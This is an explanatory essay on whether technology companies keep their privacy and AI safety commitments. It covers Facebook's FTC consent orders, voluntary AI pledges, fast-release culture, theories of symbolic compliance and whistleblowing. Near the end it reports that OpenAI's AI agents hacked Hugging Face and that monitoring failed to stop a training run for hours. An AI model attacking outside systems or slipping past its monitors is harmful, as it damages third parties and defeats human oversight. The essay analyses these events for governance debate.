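# Whether Technology Companies Keep Their AI Safety and Privacy Commitments: Release Culture, Internal Dissent and Whistleblowing

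## What technology companies promise, and how compliance can be known

Technology companies make promises to regulators, governments and the public about what they will do with people's data and how they will test artificial intelligence (AI) systems before releasing them. These promises are external commitments, whether or not a court could enforce them. Each company then writes internal policies for carrying out its commitments, which its staff must follow as they build and ship products. The two most relevant groups of companies are the large internet platforms and the frontier AI developers. The platforms, above all Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021), have worked under US privacy settlements since 2011. The frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose models and began making safety pledges to governments in 2023.

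### Four kinds of commitment

The most familiar commitment is a privacy policy. The company writes it alone and can change it, but US law forbids deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can treat a false statement about privacy as a deception. The FTC charged that Google had deceived users and violated its own privacy policy with Buzz, a social network, and Google settled in 2011, according to the chronology in *US finalizes privacy settlement with Facebook* (2012). The settlement required an independent audit every other year for 20 years.

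That settlement was a consent order, in which a company accepts duties for a fixed term, often while denying wrongdoing, and faces penalties if it breaks them. Facebook signed one too, after the FTC charged that it had told people they could keep their information private and then repeatedly allowed others to see it. The final order, announced in August 2012, required Facebook to get users' express consent before sharing data beyond their privacy settings, run a comprehensive privacy programme and obtain outside audits (FTC, 2012). The first audit was due within 180 days and the rest every two years for 20 years, according to EPIC's *Facebook’s 2011 FTC Consent Order*. Each violation could cost up to $16,000, according to eWeek's *Facebook, FTC Settlement on User-Privacy Issues Approved*. Facebook expressly denied liability, which was part of the reason FTC commissioner J. Thomas Rosch dissented.

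In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and to accept a new 20-year order with much more machinery in it. The FTC (2019) described the main parts:

- Facebook must carry out a privacy review of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it, and document its decisions.
- The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the company's compliance officers must each certify compliance with the privacy programme every quarter and with the whole order every year. A false certification exposes them personally to civil and criminal penalties.
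- An independent assessor, meaning an outside firm, must examine the privacy programme every two years. It has to gather and test its own facts and may not rely primarily on what management tells it.
- When an incident compromises the data of 500 or more users, Facebook must document it and send the record to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days of discovering it.

JD Supra's *FTC Unfriends Facebook* explains that the company picks the assessor and the FTC approves the choice. The assessor also meets every quarter with a committee of independent board members, without management present, according to a separate FTC fact sheet.

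A voluntary pledge has none of this behind it. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the US government, which appear in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to:

1. test their systems for security before release, partly through independent experts;
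2. share information about risks with one another, governments, civil society and academia;
3. protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) against hackers and insiders;
4. help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities;
5. develop watermarks or other means of telling users that content is AI-generated;
6. report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, and on appropriate and inappropriate uses;
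7. prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. develop and deploy AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies signed the White House commitments in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a way to monitor the pledges, and that companies face no penalty for ignoring voluntary measures.

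In May 2024 sixteen organisations signed a second pledge at a summit in Seoul. The pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024), repeats most of the White House list and adds a promise to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit. Such a framework, the fourth kind of commitment, is a developer's own published set of rules linking a model's dangerous capabilities to safeguards or pauses. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples.

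Under the Seoul text, a developer should use its framework to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It should also explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", it commits not to develop or deploy the model at all. The developer itself judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to proceed, though it should consider outside evaluations as appropriate. Publishing a framework was voluntary in 2024, but California's SB 53 has since made it a legal duty for large developers.

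### From a public promise to a line of code

A privacy commitment can fail in its public wording, before anyone inside the company has to carry it out. Facebook asked users for their phone numbers to turn on a security feature. In 2019 the FTC alleged that the company had not disclosed that it also used those numbers for advertising. If so, what Facebook told users about security could be true and still leave out the use they would have minded. The 2019 order bans using numbers collected for security in advertising.

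The company then has to turn the ban into an internal policy that engineers can apply. Meta's *Privacy progress update* describes hundreds of reusable internal requirements, such as a rule that staff delete user data within a certain period after a request. A rule about phone numbers would have to specify which numbers it covers, where the company stores them and which systems may read them. If its drafters overlooked one copy of the data, the company could break the order even if staff followed the rule exactly.

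A product must pass a review, the release gate, before launch. At Meta, people did almost all of this work until 2025. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire, in most cases receives an "instant decision" listing risks and requirements, and then verifies for itself that it has met them. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, kept human experts for "novel and complex issues" and audited the automated decisions. It also confirmed the questionnaire to the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, according to the IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. By March 2026, AI was doing a first pass in most cases and experts were checking for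 accuracy, according to *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* by Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer (Protti, 2026).

The weak point of a gate like this is the questionnaire. If a team builds an advertising feature on a table of contact details without knowing that the table includes security numbers, it will answer wrongly in good faith. A human reviewer reading the same answers might do no better than a machine. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that some past self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises".

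The last decision falls to the engineer who writes the code that reads the table. Meta has tried to automate part of it. Its "policy zones" attach restrictions to data so that software can use it only for allowed purposes, and other tools look for code that may break a rule. Where these controls apply, it is hard for an engineer to break the promise by accident. Elsewhere, keeping the promise depends on a person knowing the rule and remembering it under a deadline. Organisational researchers use the term "decoupling" for a gap between formal policy and what staff do every day.

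### Where fast release came from

Facebook played a large part in the history of this deadline pressure. In a February 2012 letter to investors, reproduced in *Zuckerberg the Hacker Way* (Malik, 2012), Zuckerberg explained that the company saying "Move fast and break things" meant that a firm that never breaks anything is probably moving too slowly. He argued that most growing companies fear mistakes more than they fear losing opportunities through slowness, and that it was better to release small versions quickly and learn from them than to try to get everything right at once. The Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth later defended the slogan in *Move Fast, Break Things Explained* as a warning against comfort. He compared a comfortable company to one on top of a small hill, which has to walk down into the valley before it can climb a higher one. In his view, none of this meant lower quality.

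The engineering practice behind the slogan is continuous deployment, in which programmers ship many small changes as soon as each is ready. It grew out of agile software development, a movement of the late 1990s that favoured short cycles over long plans. *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) traces the practice at Facebook to 2005 or earlier. Under the paper's definition, the decision to deploy rests largely with the developers, without a separate testing team. The photo site Flickr reported ten deployments a day in 2009.

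Facebook checked new code more carefully than the slogan suggests. *Development and Deployment at Facebook*, by Feitelson, Frachtenberg and Beck, is the most detailed early account, and two of the three worked at the company. It describes roughly 1,000 engineers, three release engineers and no quality assurance department. A second engineer reviewed every line of code. New versions went first to internal servers, then to a small fraction of users, then to everyone. Some internet companies let any engineer deploy at will, but Facebook chose scheduled daily and weekly releases because it stored so much personal data, and it held privacy code to a higher standard.

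Facebook dropped the slogan "Move fast and break things" on 30 April 2014, when Zuckerberg told a developer conference that the new one was "Move fast with stable infrastructure". The Next Web (2014) reported that he also guaranteed two years of stability for the interfaces on which outside developers built their apps. The two reasons he gave for the change concerned reliability rather than privacy. AP quoted him as saying that fixing bugs "was slowing us down". Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg Explains Why Facebook Doesn't 'Move Fast And Break Things' Anymore* reported his argument that a company can build further on a product if it does not have to fix it ten times.

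Releases then became more frequent. Facebook's *Rapid release at massive scale* reports that the company had for years updated its website three times a day, with 500 to 700 changes picked daily. It switched to continuous release in 2017. In *Scaling Releases*, Meta engineers Kotovs and McGinty report about ten releases and thousands of changes a day in 2024, with changes reaching users an average of 4.5 hours after an engineer committed them. They aim for releases that are good enough for a few hours, and they set a high bar for stopping one over a late error because the next release can usually include the fix.

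Meta reviews about 1,800 products, features and data practices a month at its release gate, while thousands of code changes a day in one codebase add up to at least tens of thousands a month. Many of those changes belong to a single reviewed feature or touch no personal data, so the gap does not prove that anything escapes review. But most changes evidently reach users without a review of their own, and somebody has to judge which ones count as a "new or modified" practice. Quick repair also suits some faults better than others. It works for a broken button, which an engineer can fix in an afternoon, but not for personal data that an outside company has copied, because nobody can recall it.

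### Broken, narrowed, rewritten or unproven

People who accuse a company of failing to keep its word may mean different things. The simplest is a breach, in which the company does something it said it would not do. For example, Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would stop letting outside developers collect data about the friends of people who used their apps. The FTC alleged that Facebook kept sharing such data with some apps until at least June 2018.

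A company can also keep a promise by reading it narrowly. The White House commitments of July 2023 applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Under that wording, a company slightly behind the leaders could release a new flagship model without having to run the promised tests. In September 2023 the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced one. That closed the gap for flagship models, but a smaller model released alongside the flagship was still exempt.

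The September change widened the promise, but companies can also narrow their own commitments. Under the Seoul text, signatories' approaches "may evolve", provided that they publish the change and their reasons. A developer that loosens its framework before a launch and announces the change does not breach the text, even if the public loses a protection it was counting on. Anyone checking compliance therefore needs to know which version was in force at the time.

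Finally, a company may have kept a promise but be unable or unwilling to show it. Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the public documents of 16 companies for evidence on each. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on the security of model weights. A zero means only that the search found no sufficient public documentation. The company may still have protected its weights, and it might have good security reasons for keeping quiet. The vagueness of the promises also made them harder to score. Two scorers working independently agreed on only about three-quarters of the 480 company-indicator pairs before discussion.

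### Where the evidence comes from

Claims about compliance differ in legal standing. An allegation is an unproven charge, and the FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a violation has occurred or is about to occur to file a complaint. A finding is the conclusion a court or regulator reaches after weighing the evidence. An admission comes from the company itself. Consent orders usually settle a case before anyone reaches a finding, so the charges remain allegations even when the company pays $5 billion.

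The facts underneath come from four places, and each leans in its own direction.

Company documents, such as privacy policies, safety reports, engineering blogs and Meta's privacy update, are the most plentiful source and often the only description of how an internal process is supposed to work. Companies choose what to put in them. All 16 companies in the study by Wang and colleagues published their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models, while only Anthropic documented a programme for detecting insider threats. These documents are good evidence that a rule exists, but much weaker evidence that staff follow it.

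Outside assessments should correct for that, and sometimes they do. An assessor under a consent order can see records that the public cannot. But the company selects the assessor, so a firm that wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient, and the order defines what the firm examines. In 2019 the FTC insisted on independent sampling and testing, which addresses one weakness, that an assessment can largely repeat management's assurances. Academics who score companies have no obligations to them, but usually have to work from what the companies have published.

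Insiders can describe what happens when a rule conflicts with a launch date. But those who speak are more likely to be worried or aggrieved, and each has seen only part of the company. Several of the current and former Meta employees in Allyn and Bond's report spoke anonymously, some for fear of reprisal, which makes their accounts harder to check. Krieger, who gave his name, had left three years before the change he was discussing. Insider testimony is strongest when documents accompany it, as the internal slides did in the Meta report.

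Incidents, such as a leak of personal data or a model that behaves dangerously after release, are hard to explain away, but they show only the failures that somebody noticed. A company that searches hard for its own mistakes will report more of them than a careless one. Reporting rules also exclude some incidents. Facebook, for example, has a 30-day reporting duty only for incidents that affect at least 500 users. A count of incidents doesn't give a failure rate unless someone knows how many launches went well. A year without reported incidents may mean that the safeguards worked, that the company was lucky, or that nobody looked.

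## Four views of what makes a company keep its promises

People can disagree about what a year without reported violations means because they have different ideas of why a company would keep its promises. Some credit the company's own privacy and safety staff. Others suspect that internal rules are mostly for show. A third group trusts employees who are willing to speak up, and a fourth trusts only inspectors with legal powers. Few people hold only one of these views, and most of the writers discussed here would accept some part of the others.

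### Company self-government

One argument for letting companies govern themselves is that laws fall behind the products they regulate. Lawmakers write a rule for the products they know about, but by the time it takes effect, companies are collecting other data in other ways. A firm can then follow the rule exactly and still do something its users would hate. Someone who works inside the company sees the product before launch, understands how it uses data, and can get it changed while changes are still easy. If such people are competent and executives listen to them, they should protect users better than a detailed statute would.

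Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, gave this argument its best-known empirical support in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They wanted to explain why large American companies were appointing chief privacy officers and giving them real seniority, even though critics regarded US privacy law as patchy and weak compared with European law. They interviewed privacy officers regarded as leaders in the field about how they understood their work, first in the United States and then in Germany, Spain, France and the UK.

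The American privacy officers talked about customers' expectations and did not see their job mainly as obeying statutes. They asked whether people would feel betrayed if they learned what the company was doing with their data, a question that applies even to products no lawmaker has thought of. The strongest officers had access to top executives and had staff inside the business units, so somebody raised privacy while engineers were still designing. Bamberger and Mulligan found a similar pattern in Germany. In Spain and France, privacy work more often meant paperwork for the regulator, and the people doing it were further from product decisions.

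Bamberger and Mulligan saw a role for government. They gave much of the credit to state laws that force firms to tell customers about data breaches and to the FTC, whose power over "unfair or deceptive" practices is so broad that a company can't be sure what the agency will object to next. Privacy officers could point to both when making their case to their bosses. So the book supports self-government under the threat of legal action, which is a weaker claim than self-government alone. Its interviewees were also describing their own work, and the original US study had only nine of them. Their accounts show what a strong privacy office does, but not how many companies have one.

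OpenAI applies similar reasoning to AI under the name "iterative deployment". It releases a series of gradually stronger systems, watches how people use them and tightens the safeguards as problems come up. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the approach in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than people. Put together with OpenAI's other statements from those years, the argument goes roughly like this:

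1. Nobody can predict in a laboratory all the ways in which people will use or abuse a new system.
2. Real use reveals problems that testing misses. A company that runs the model on its own servers can then respond by blocking a user or changing the model.
3. Much stronger systems are coming. It is better to make mistakes while the systems are weak, and to let governments and the public adapt in steps, than to work in secret and then release something very powerful with a single chance to get it right.
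4. So a developer should release early and repeatedly, and become more cautious as its systems become more capable.

Some experience at OpenAI supports the first two steps. Miles Brundage and colleagues, then at the company, described it in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). Before OpenAI released GPT-3, an early language model, its staff worried a great deal about political disinformation. The abuse they later found included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. A longer review before launch might well have improved the defences against disinformation and still missed these other uses.

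On this view, a company must still test before release, but it must also keep its promise of safety over the months of use that follow. If it finds a fault and repairs it within days, the process has worked. As with Facebook's software releases, the argument depends on most faults being small enough to repair.

Defenders of self-government also think it needs some secrecy. Executives fear that whistleblowing, an insider's disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger, could make their companies unmanageable, and that staff could release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, is sympathetic to whistleblowers but says executives "rightly fear" this.

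Candour is a better argument for confidentiality than trade secrets. A privacy reviewer should be able to write "this feature will expose people's locations" without expecting the sentence to appear in a newspaper or in court. Reviewers who expect that will write something vaguer or raise the problem only in conversation, and the next engineer will not find the warning. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this reasoning in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). It let companies keep employees' communications with company lawyers confidential, partly because lawyers cannot give good advice unless people speak frankly to them.

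Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made a similar complaint in November 2019, when he cut the company's weekly all-staff meeting to once a month. He told employees that a coordinated effort to share the meeting's conversations outside the company had made candid discussion there harder. An employee who distrusted management could answer that people leak when speaking candidly inside the company no longer achieves anything. Both explanations can be true, and each problem can make the other worse.

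None of this requires a company to silence its staff. A firm that wants to correct its own mistakes needs to hear about them, so it has a selfish reason to build good internal channels. Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, told Transformer that well-structured internal reporting reduces misconduct and catches risks early. The executives would agree with him on that, but they disagree with him about what an employee may do once the internal channel has failed.

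### Decoupling and symbolic compliance

Sociologists have a less flattering account of why companies appoint privacy officers. The theory behind it comes from a 1977 article, *Institutionalized Organizations*, in which John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out to explain why organisations adopt elaborate formal structures that seem to have little to do with how their staff work.

Meyer and Rowan argued that an organisation cannot survive on efficiency alone. Investors, officials and customers must also regard it as a proper organisation of its kind, so it needs the departments, plans and procedures that people in its society consider rational. Meyer and Rowan called these beliefs about what is rational "myths", because people accept them without checking whether the procedures work. Sometimes a procedure interferes with daily work. If managers drop it, the organisation loses legitimacy, and if they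 follow it strictly, the work suffers. So they keep the procedure formally but carry on working as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

Keeping the two apart takes some effort. Managers leave goals vague, delegate the details to professionals and avoid inspecting results too closely. Everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan observed that hospitals define their output as treating patients rather than curing them, and that schools produce students rather than learning. A privacy department could similarly define its output as completed reviews. Meta's figure of about 1,800 reviews a month measures how much reviewing the company does, and on this theory an outsider should not treat it as a measure of how well the company protects anyone's data.

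Decoupling is a stronger theory than plain hypocrisy because it can explain how a company full of well-meaning people keeps breaking its word. The executive who announces the policy and the officer who runs it may both believe in it.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, extended the idea to legal duties in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) and later in *Working Law* (2016). She studied employment discrimination, which the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade without spelling out what employers had to do. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with written policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which spread from firm to firm until they seemed to be what the law required. Judges then began to treat them as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they had made any difference, so employers had helped define what the law required of them.

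In two 1998 decisions, *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, the Supreme Court let employers defend themselves against some claims of harassment by a supervisor if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures offered. A complaints office can therefore protect a company in court whether or not it helps the employees who might complain.

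Edelman called these arrangements "symbolic structures", and symbolic compliance means adopting them to display obedience to the law. She didn't claim that all of them were empty, and some grievance offices staffed by determined people did change their companies. But she argued that an outsider can't tell whether an office has any effect just from the fact that it exists.

Ari Ezra Waldman, a scholar of law and sociology, applied this argument to technology companies, partly in reply to Bamberger and Mulligan. In *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he accepted that chief privacy officers might be sincere and influential but doubted that their influence reached the people who build products. So he went further down the organisation and interviewed engineers and other technologists about how they designed products, as well as the lawyers who wrote privacy notices. *Industry Unbound* (2021)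 draws on interviews with scores of technology workers and on internal documents.

The technologists Waldman met in the earlier study tended to think of privacy narrowly, some as encryption and others as giving users a notice and a choice. Privacy played little part in their designs. Lawyers drafted notices with hardly any input from the people designing the product, which is one way a privacy policy and a product can come to differ without anyone intending it. In the book, he describes companies that treat privacy assessments largely as forms to complete, and privacy staff who lack the power to stop a product. Many of these people considered themselves privacy advocates, but in his account they spent much of their time on work that let data collection go ahead, and their companies' habits and vocabulary made this feel normal.

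Waldman concludes nearly the opposite of Bamberger and Mulligan. If the company's own organisation weakens privacy rules, more internal process will produce more paperwork, and the law has to demand something other than process. His evidence has the usual weaknesses of insider accounts, and his sample of technology workers was not random.

Both studies may well describe their interviewees accurately. A chief privacy officer may hold firm views and influence the board while an engineer three levels down has never heard from the privacy team. In that case, it matters how far the officer's influence reaches within the company, and interviews at only one level cannot show this.

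The strongest reason to expect decoupling is that outsiders can see a company's policies much more easily than its practices. A regulator, journalist or customer can read a published policy in an afternoon, but finding out whether thousands of employees follow it takes access, time and expertise. While that remains true, a company gets most of the credit for a policy when it announces it, and faces most of the drawbacks later, each time the policy delays a product. The same applies to a frontier safety framework, especially when the developer judges its own results.

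### Employees as the check

Supporters of whistleblowing reason that if outsiders can read a company's policy but not observe its practice, someone who can observe it has to tell them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Call on AI Companies* (2025) argues that employees are often the first people able to spot a dangerous development or a safety shortcut, and may be the only ones. The problem is worse in AI because developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them. A danger that arises during that period may leave no trace that a customer or an outside researcher could find.

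Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, turned the argument into demands in June 2024. Their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the premise that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. The companies also hold a great deal of private information about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, and had only weak obligations to share it with governments. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stood in their way. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered limited help because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories broke no law. The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

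1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk-related concerns. Nor will it punish such criticism by withholding financial benefits that a person has already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise these concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise such concerns with the public, the board, regulators or an independent organisation, provided that they protect trade secrets.
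4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Retaliation means punishing someone for raising a concern, for example by dismissing them.

The fourth principle goes furthest, but the signatories attached a concession to it. They agreed that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should try it first. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public. This is a fairly direct answer to executives who worry about leaks, because a company can reduce public disclosures by building a channel that people trust. The principle doesn't specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. An employee and an employer will often disagree about that, and the employee usually has to decide before anyone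 else has ruled on it.

OpenAI responded at the time that it was proud of its record of providing capable and safe systems and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to its existing channels, including an anonymous hotline.

Some evidence suggests that most insiders try the internal route anyway. The *Call on AI Companies* cites figures from the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, in which three-quarters of the people who received awards for their reports had first tried to raise the matter inside their organisation. The figure covers only award recipients, not people whose company dealt with the problem or people who gave up, so it can't show how often internal channels work. It is still evidence against the idea that whistleblowers go to the authorities at the first disagreement.

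The same document identifies a problem specific to voluntary promises. If an AI developer breaks its own safety framework, and that framework is only a company policy, the breach may not be illegal. An engineer who reports it may then have no legal protection unless the company has granted it in a form that a court will enforce. Whistleblower law would therefore give employees the least protection when they report breaches of commitments that nothing else enforces.

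By October 2026 the argument had become angrier. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), who between them had worked inside a frontier AI lab and helped AI whistleblowers, criticized the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed the accord in late September. President Trump called its four commitments "morally binding". One of them was to partner with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

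Turner, Scorah and Koch argue that a company which controls the information also controls what its auditor learns. In July, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. They say that OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and that it kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. They add that two days after the accord, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of them a point of contact for an outside evaluator. OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information, which the researchers dispute. Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

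They conclude from this record that under voluntary self-policing a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". In their argument, employees are a source of information for outside auditors, not a replacement for them. An evaluator who receives only a prepared file depends on whoever prepared it, but one who is allowed to talk freely to staff can find out what questions to ask. If that is right, employees' freedom to talk matters even to people who would rather rely on inspectors.

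### Outside enforcement

Even courageous employees have weaknesses as a check on their company. They depend on it for their pay and often for shares worth more than their pay. They work to the same deadlines as their managers, and they like their colleagues. They also can't report a danger that nobody at the company knows how to recognise. Anyone who takes these points seriously will want somebody outside the company to set the standard and check that the company meets it, with the power to stop a launch.

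David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI gave some of these points unusual weight because he had worked on the company's own safety process. He spent three and a half years there, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. He explained his decision on 3 October 2026 in an essay for *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

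Robinson called his colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026). But he thought a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" could not take the care its technology needed. He mainly criticized iterative deployment, writing that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" and that the time for that was over.

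华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese retelling of the essay, gives his reasoning at greater length. Its tone is sensational, but it is useful for the outline of his argument. In that account, Robinson says that relying on finding problems and then improving the guardrails is bound to fail sometimes, and that the failures get bigger as the systems get stronger. He points to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI strengthened its security afterwards, but the defences soon failed again. Monitoring software raised an alarm but didn't shut the model down, and it took two and a half hours for someone to stop the training run by hand.

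Iterative deployment rests on the assumption that the developer will be able to repair whatever goes wrong. Robinson accepts that trial and error worked for ChatGPT, but he thinks it stops working once a single failure can do irreversible damage. He asks readers to imagine AI agents that behave like ransomware gangs and lock up hospitals' computers.

He wants AI labs to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, which have several layers of protection and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake does not lead to a disaster. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or reactors from melting down. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. He also wants scientists to find ways to make sure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds substantially stronger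 systems.

The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that Robinson insists rules and new laws are not enough, and he blames culture in the title of his essay. But 华尔街见闻 reports that he concludes the push for safety can only come from outside the company, because people inside are too busy sprinting to consider major changes. The two reports are consistent if he regards outside pressure as necessary but not sufficient.

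Robinson's comparison supports outside enforcement more strongly than his own conclusions do. A US nuclear operator needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to start a reactor, even if its own staff judge the risk acceptable, and the commission also stations inspectors at the plants. The culture of care that Robinson admires developed in companies that knew an official could shut them down. In the privacy cases, the closest equivalent to the regulator is the independent assessor, who cannot block a product.

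OpenAI rejected Robinson's account. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage and secure, adding that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. In the week of the essay, it had shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. The News International reports that it had also stopped training its most advanced models. A believer in self-government would say this shows a release gate working. Robinson's supporters could answer that OpenAI acted only after its agents had attacked other organisations.

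Others who knew OpenAI well were divided, according to 华尔街见闻. Joshua Achiam, who had spent almost nine years there, agreed with the central criticism and said that safety practices that had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents. Brundage, who had helped write OpenAI's 2022 account of what it learned from releasing GPT-3, thought that iterative deployment might have made sense then but no longer did. The pseudonymous commentator roon told Brundage that he had nothing to regret, because iterative deployment had been a huge success.

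Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor and OpenAI researcher, compared AI's progress over a few years to aviation's progress from the Wright brothers to an industry carrying billions of passengers. Aviation had decades to learn its safety lessons, often from disasters, so the methods Robinson wants to borrow also came from trial and error. An outside inspector of AI would need to know what to inspect, and some of that knowledge may not exist yet in any industry. That gap weakens the claim that other people already know how to do this, though it supports developing the new science Robinson wants, and perhaps slowing down until it arrives.

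### Where they disagree about the facts

Evidence won't settle the part of the dispute that concerns values, such as how long a company should delay a useful product for a small reduction in risk. But the four views also imply different answers to questions of fact.

- Do staff follow internal policies? Bamberger and Mulligan's work would lead one to expect that they do where privacy officers have authority and people close to the product. Meyer and Rowan would expect a gap, and a wider one where outsiders can't see the practice. Finding that a company has many policies does not help to choose between them. It is more useful to look at what happened when a policy stood in the way of a launch.
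- Does speed cause breaches? Altman and Robinson would both expect failures after release. Altman's case requires them to be smaller and easier to repair than the failures that would follow from slower, larger releases, while Robinson expects them to grow with the power of the systems. It isn't enough to find that a breach happened at a company that was in a hurry. Somebody has to show that more time would have prevented it, and some breaches come from a decision that no amount of extra time would have changed.
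- Does internal objection work? Self-government depends on it, since a professional who can never change a product protects nobody. Waldman's account suggests that companies may listen politely, record the objection and carry on. The useful cases are therefore those in which an objection cost the company something. They are hard to find from outside, because an objection that succeeds early leaves no scandal behind it.
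- Does disclosure to outsiders work? The Right to Warn signatories expected the public and regulators to act on what insiders told them. Executives expect disclosure to make staff more guarded with one another. Both could happen in the same case, and a disclosure can also fill the newspapers for a month without changing how the company behaves.
- Does law bind? People who favour outside enforcement think it does when an inspector can see the practice and impose a cost that the company cannot shrug off. Edelman's work gives a reason for doubt, because companies can turn a legal duty into another procedure and then persuade judges or regulators to accept the procedure as compliance. Bamberger and Mulligan would add that a vague law with an active regulator behind it may achieve more than a detailed one. A large fine does not decide the matter, since a company may pay it and change very little.

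## Whether privacy promises are followed in practice

Facebook has left the fullest record of how a company carries out its privacy promises. It has been under an FTC consent order since 2012, and the record includes two settlements with the agency, a third set of charges and hundreds of pages of filings. Google, Twitter and Uber have shorter records, but these help to show whether other companies share Facebook's problems.

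### Facebook under its first order

The FTC's first case against Facebook concerned statements that did not match the product. According to the 2023 *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, which lists the original charges, Facebook told users they could limit who received their information, but outside developers could still get it. Facebook said nobody would be able to see the photos and videos of people who had deleted or deactivated their accounts, then went on allowing access to them. It also made public some information that users may have set to private, without warning them first.

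Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to carry out the outside assessments that the order required. In its report on the two years to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. That period included December 2015, when Facebook learned from a newspaper that the maker of a personality quiz had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The quiz had collected data from about 87 million profiles, mostly those of people who had never taken it, because Facebook had let apps collect information about their users' friends.

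The FTC later alleged that Facebook had broken the order within months of its becoming final. Besides the sharing of friends' data and the use of security phone numbers for advertising, its 2019 complaint covered privacy settings and facial recognition. Facebook's privacy pages let users restrict their posts to friends, but the apps those friends used could still collect the posts unless the user found a separate setting. The FTC also alleged that Facebook had implied it would use facial recognition only on people who opted in, when tens of millions would have had to opt out, according to *FTC Unfriends Facebook*.

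The most damaging charge concerned outside developers. Facebook had written rules about what they could do with data, but the majority of commissioners said in the FTC's (2019) statement on the settlement that the company had "allowed financial considerations to affect decisions" about enforcing them. If this is true, Facebook had a policy and staff to apply it, but went easier on some developers because of the money they brought in. This is much closer to what Meyer and Rowan meant by decoupling than a software fault would be.

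Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), Facebook paid $5 billion to settle every claim that it had violated the 2012 order before 12 June 2019, and no court decided whether those claims were true.

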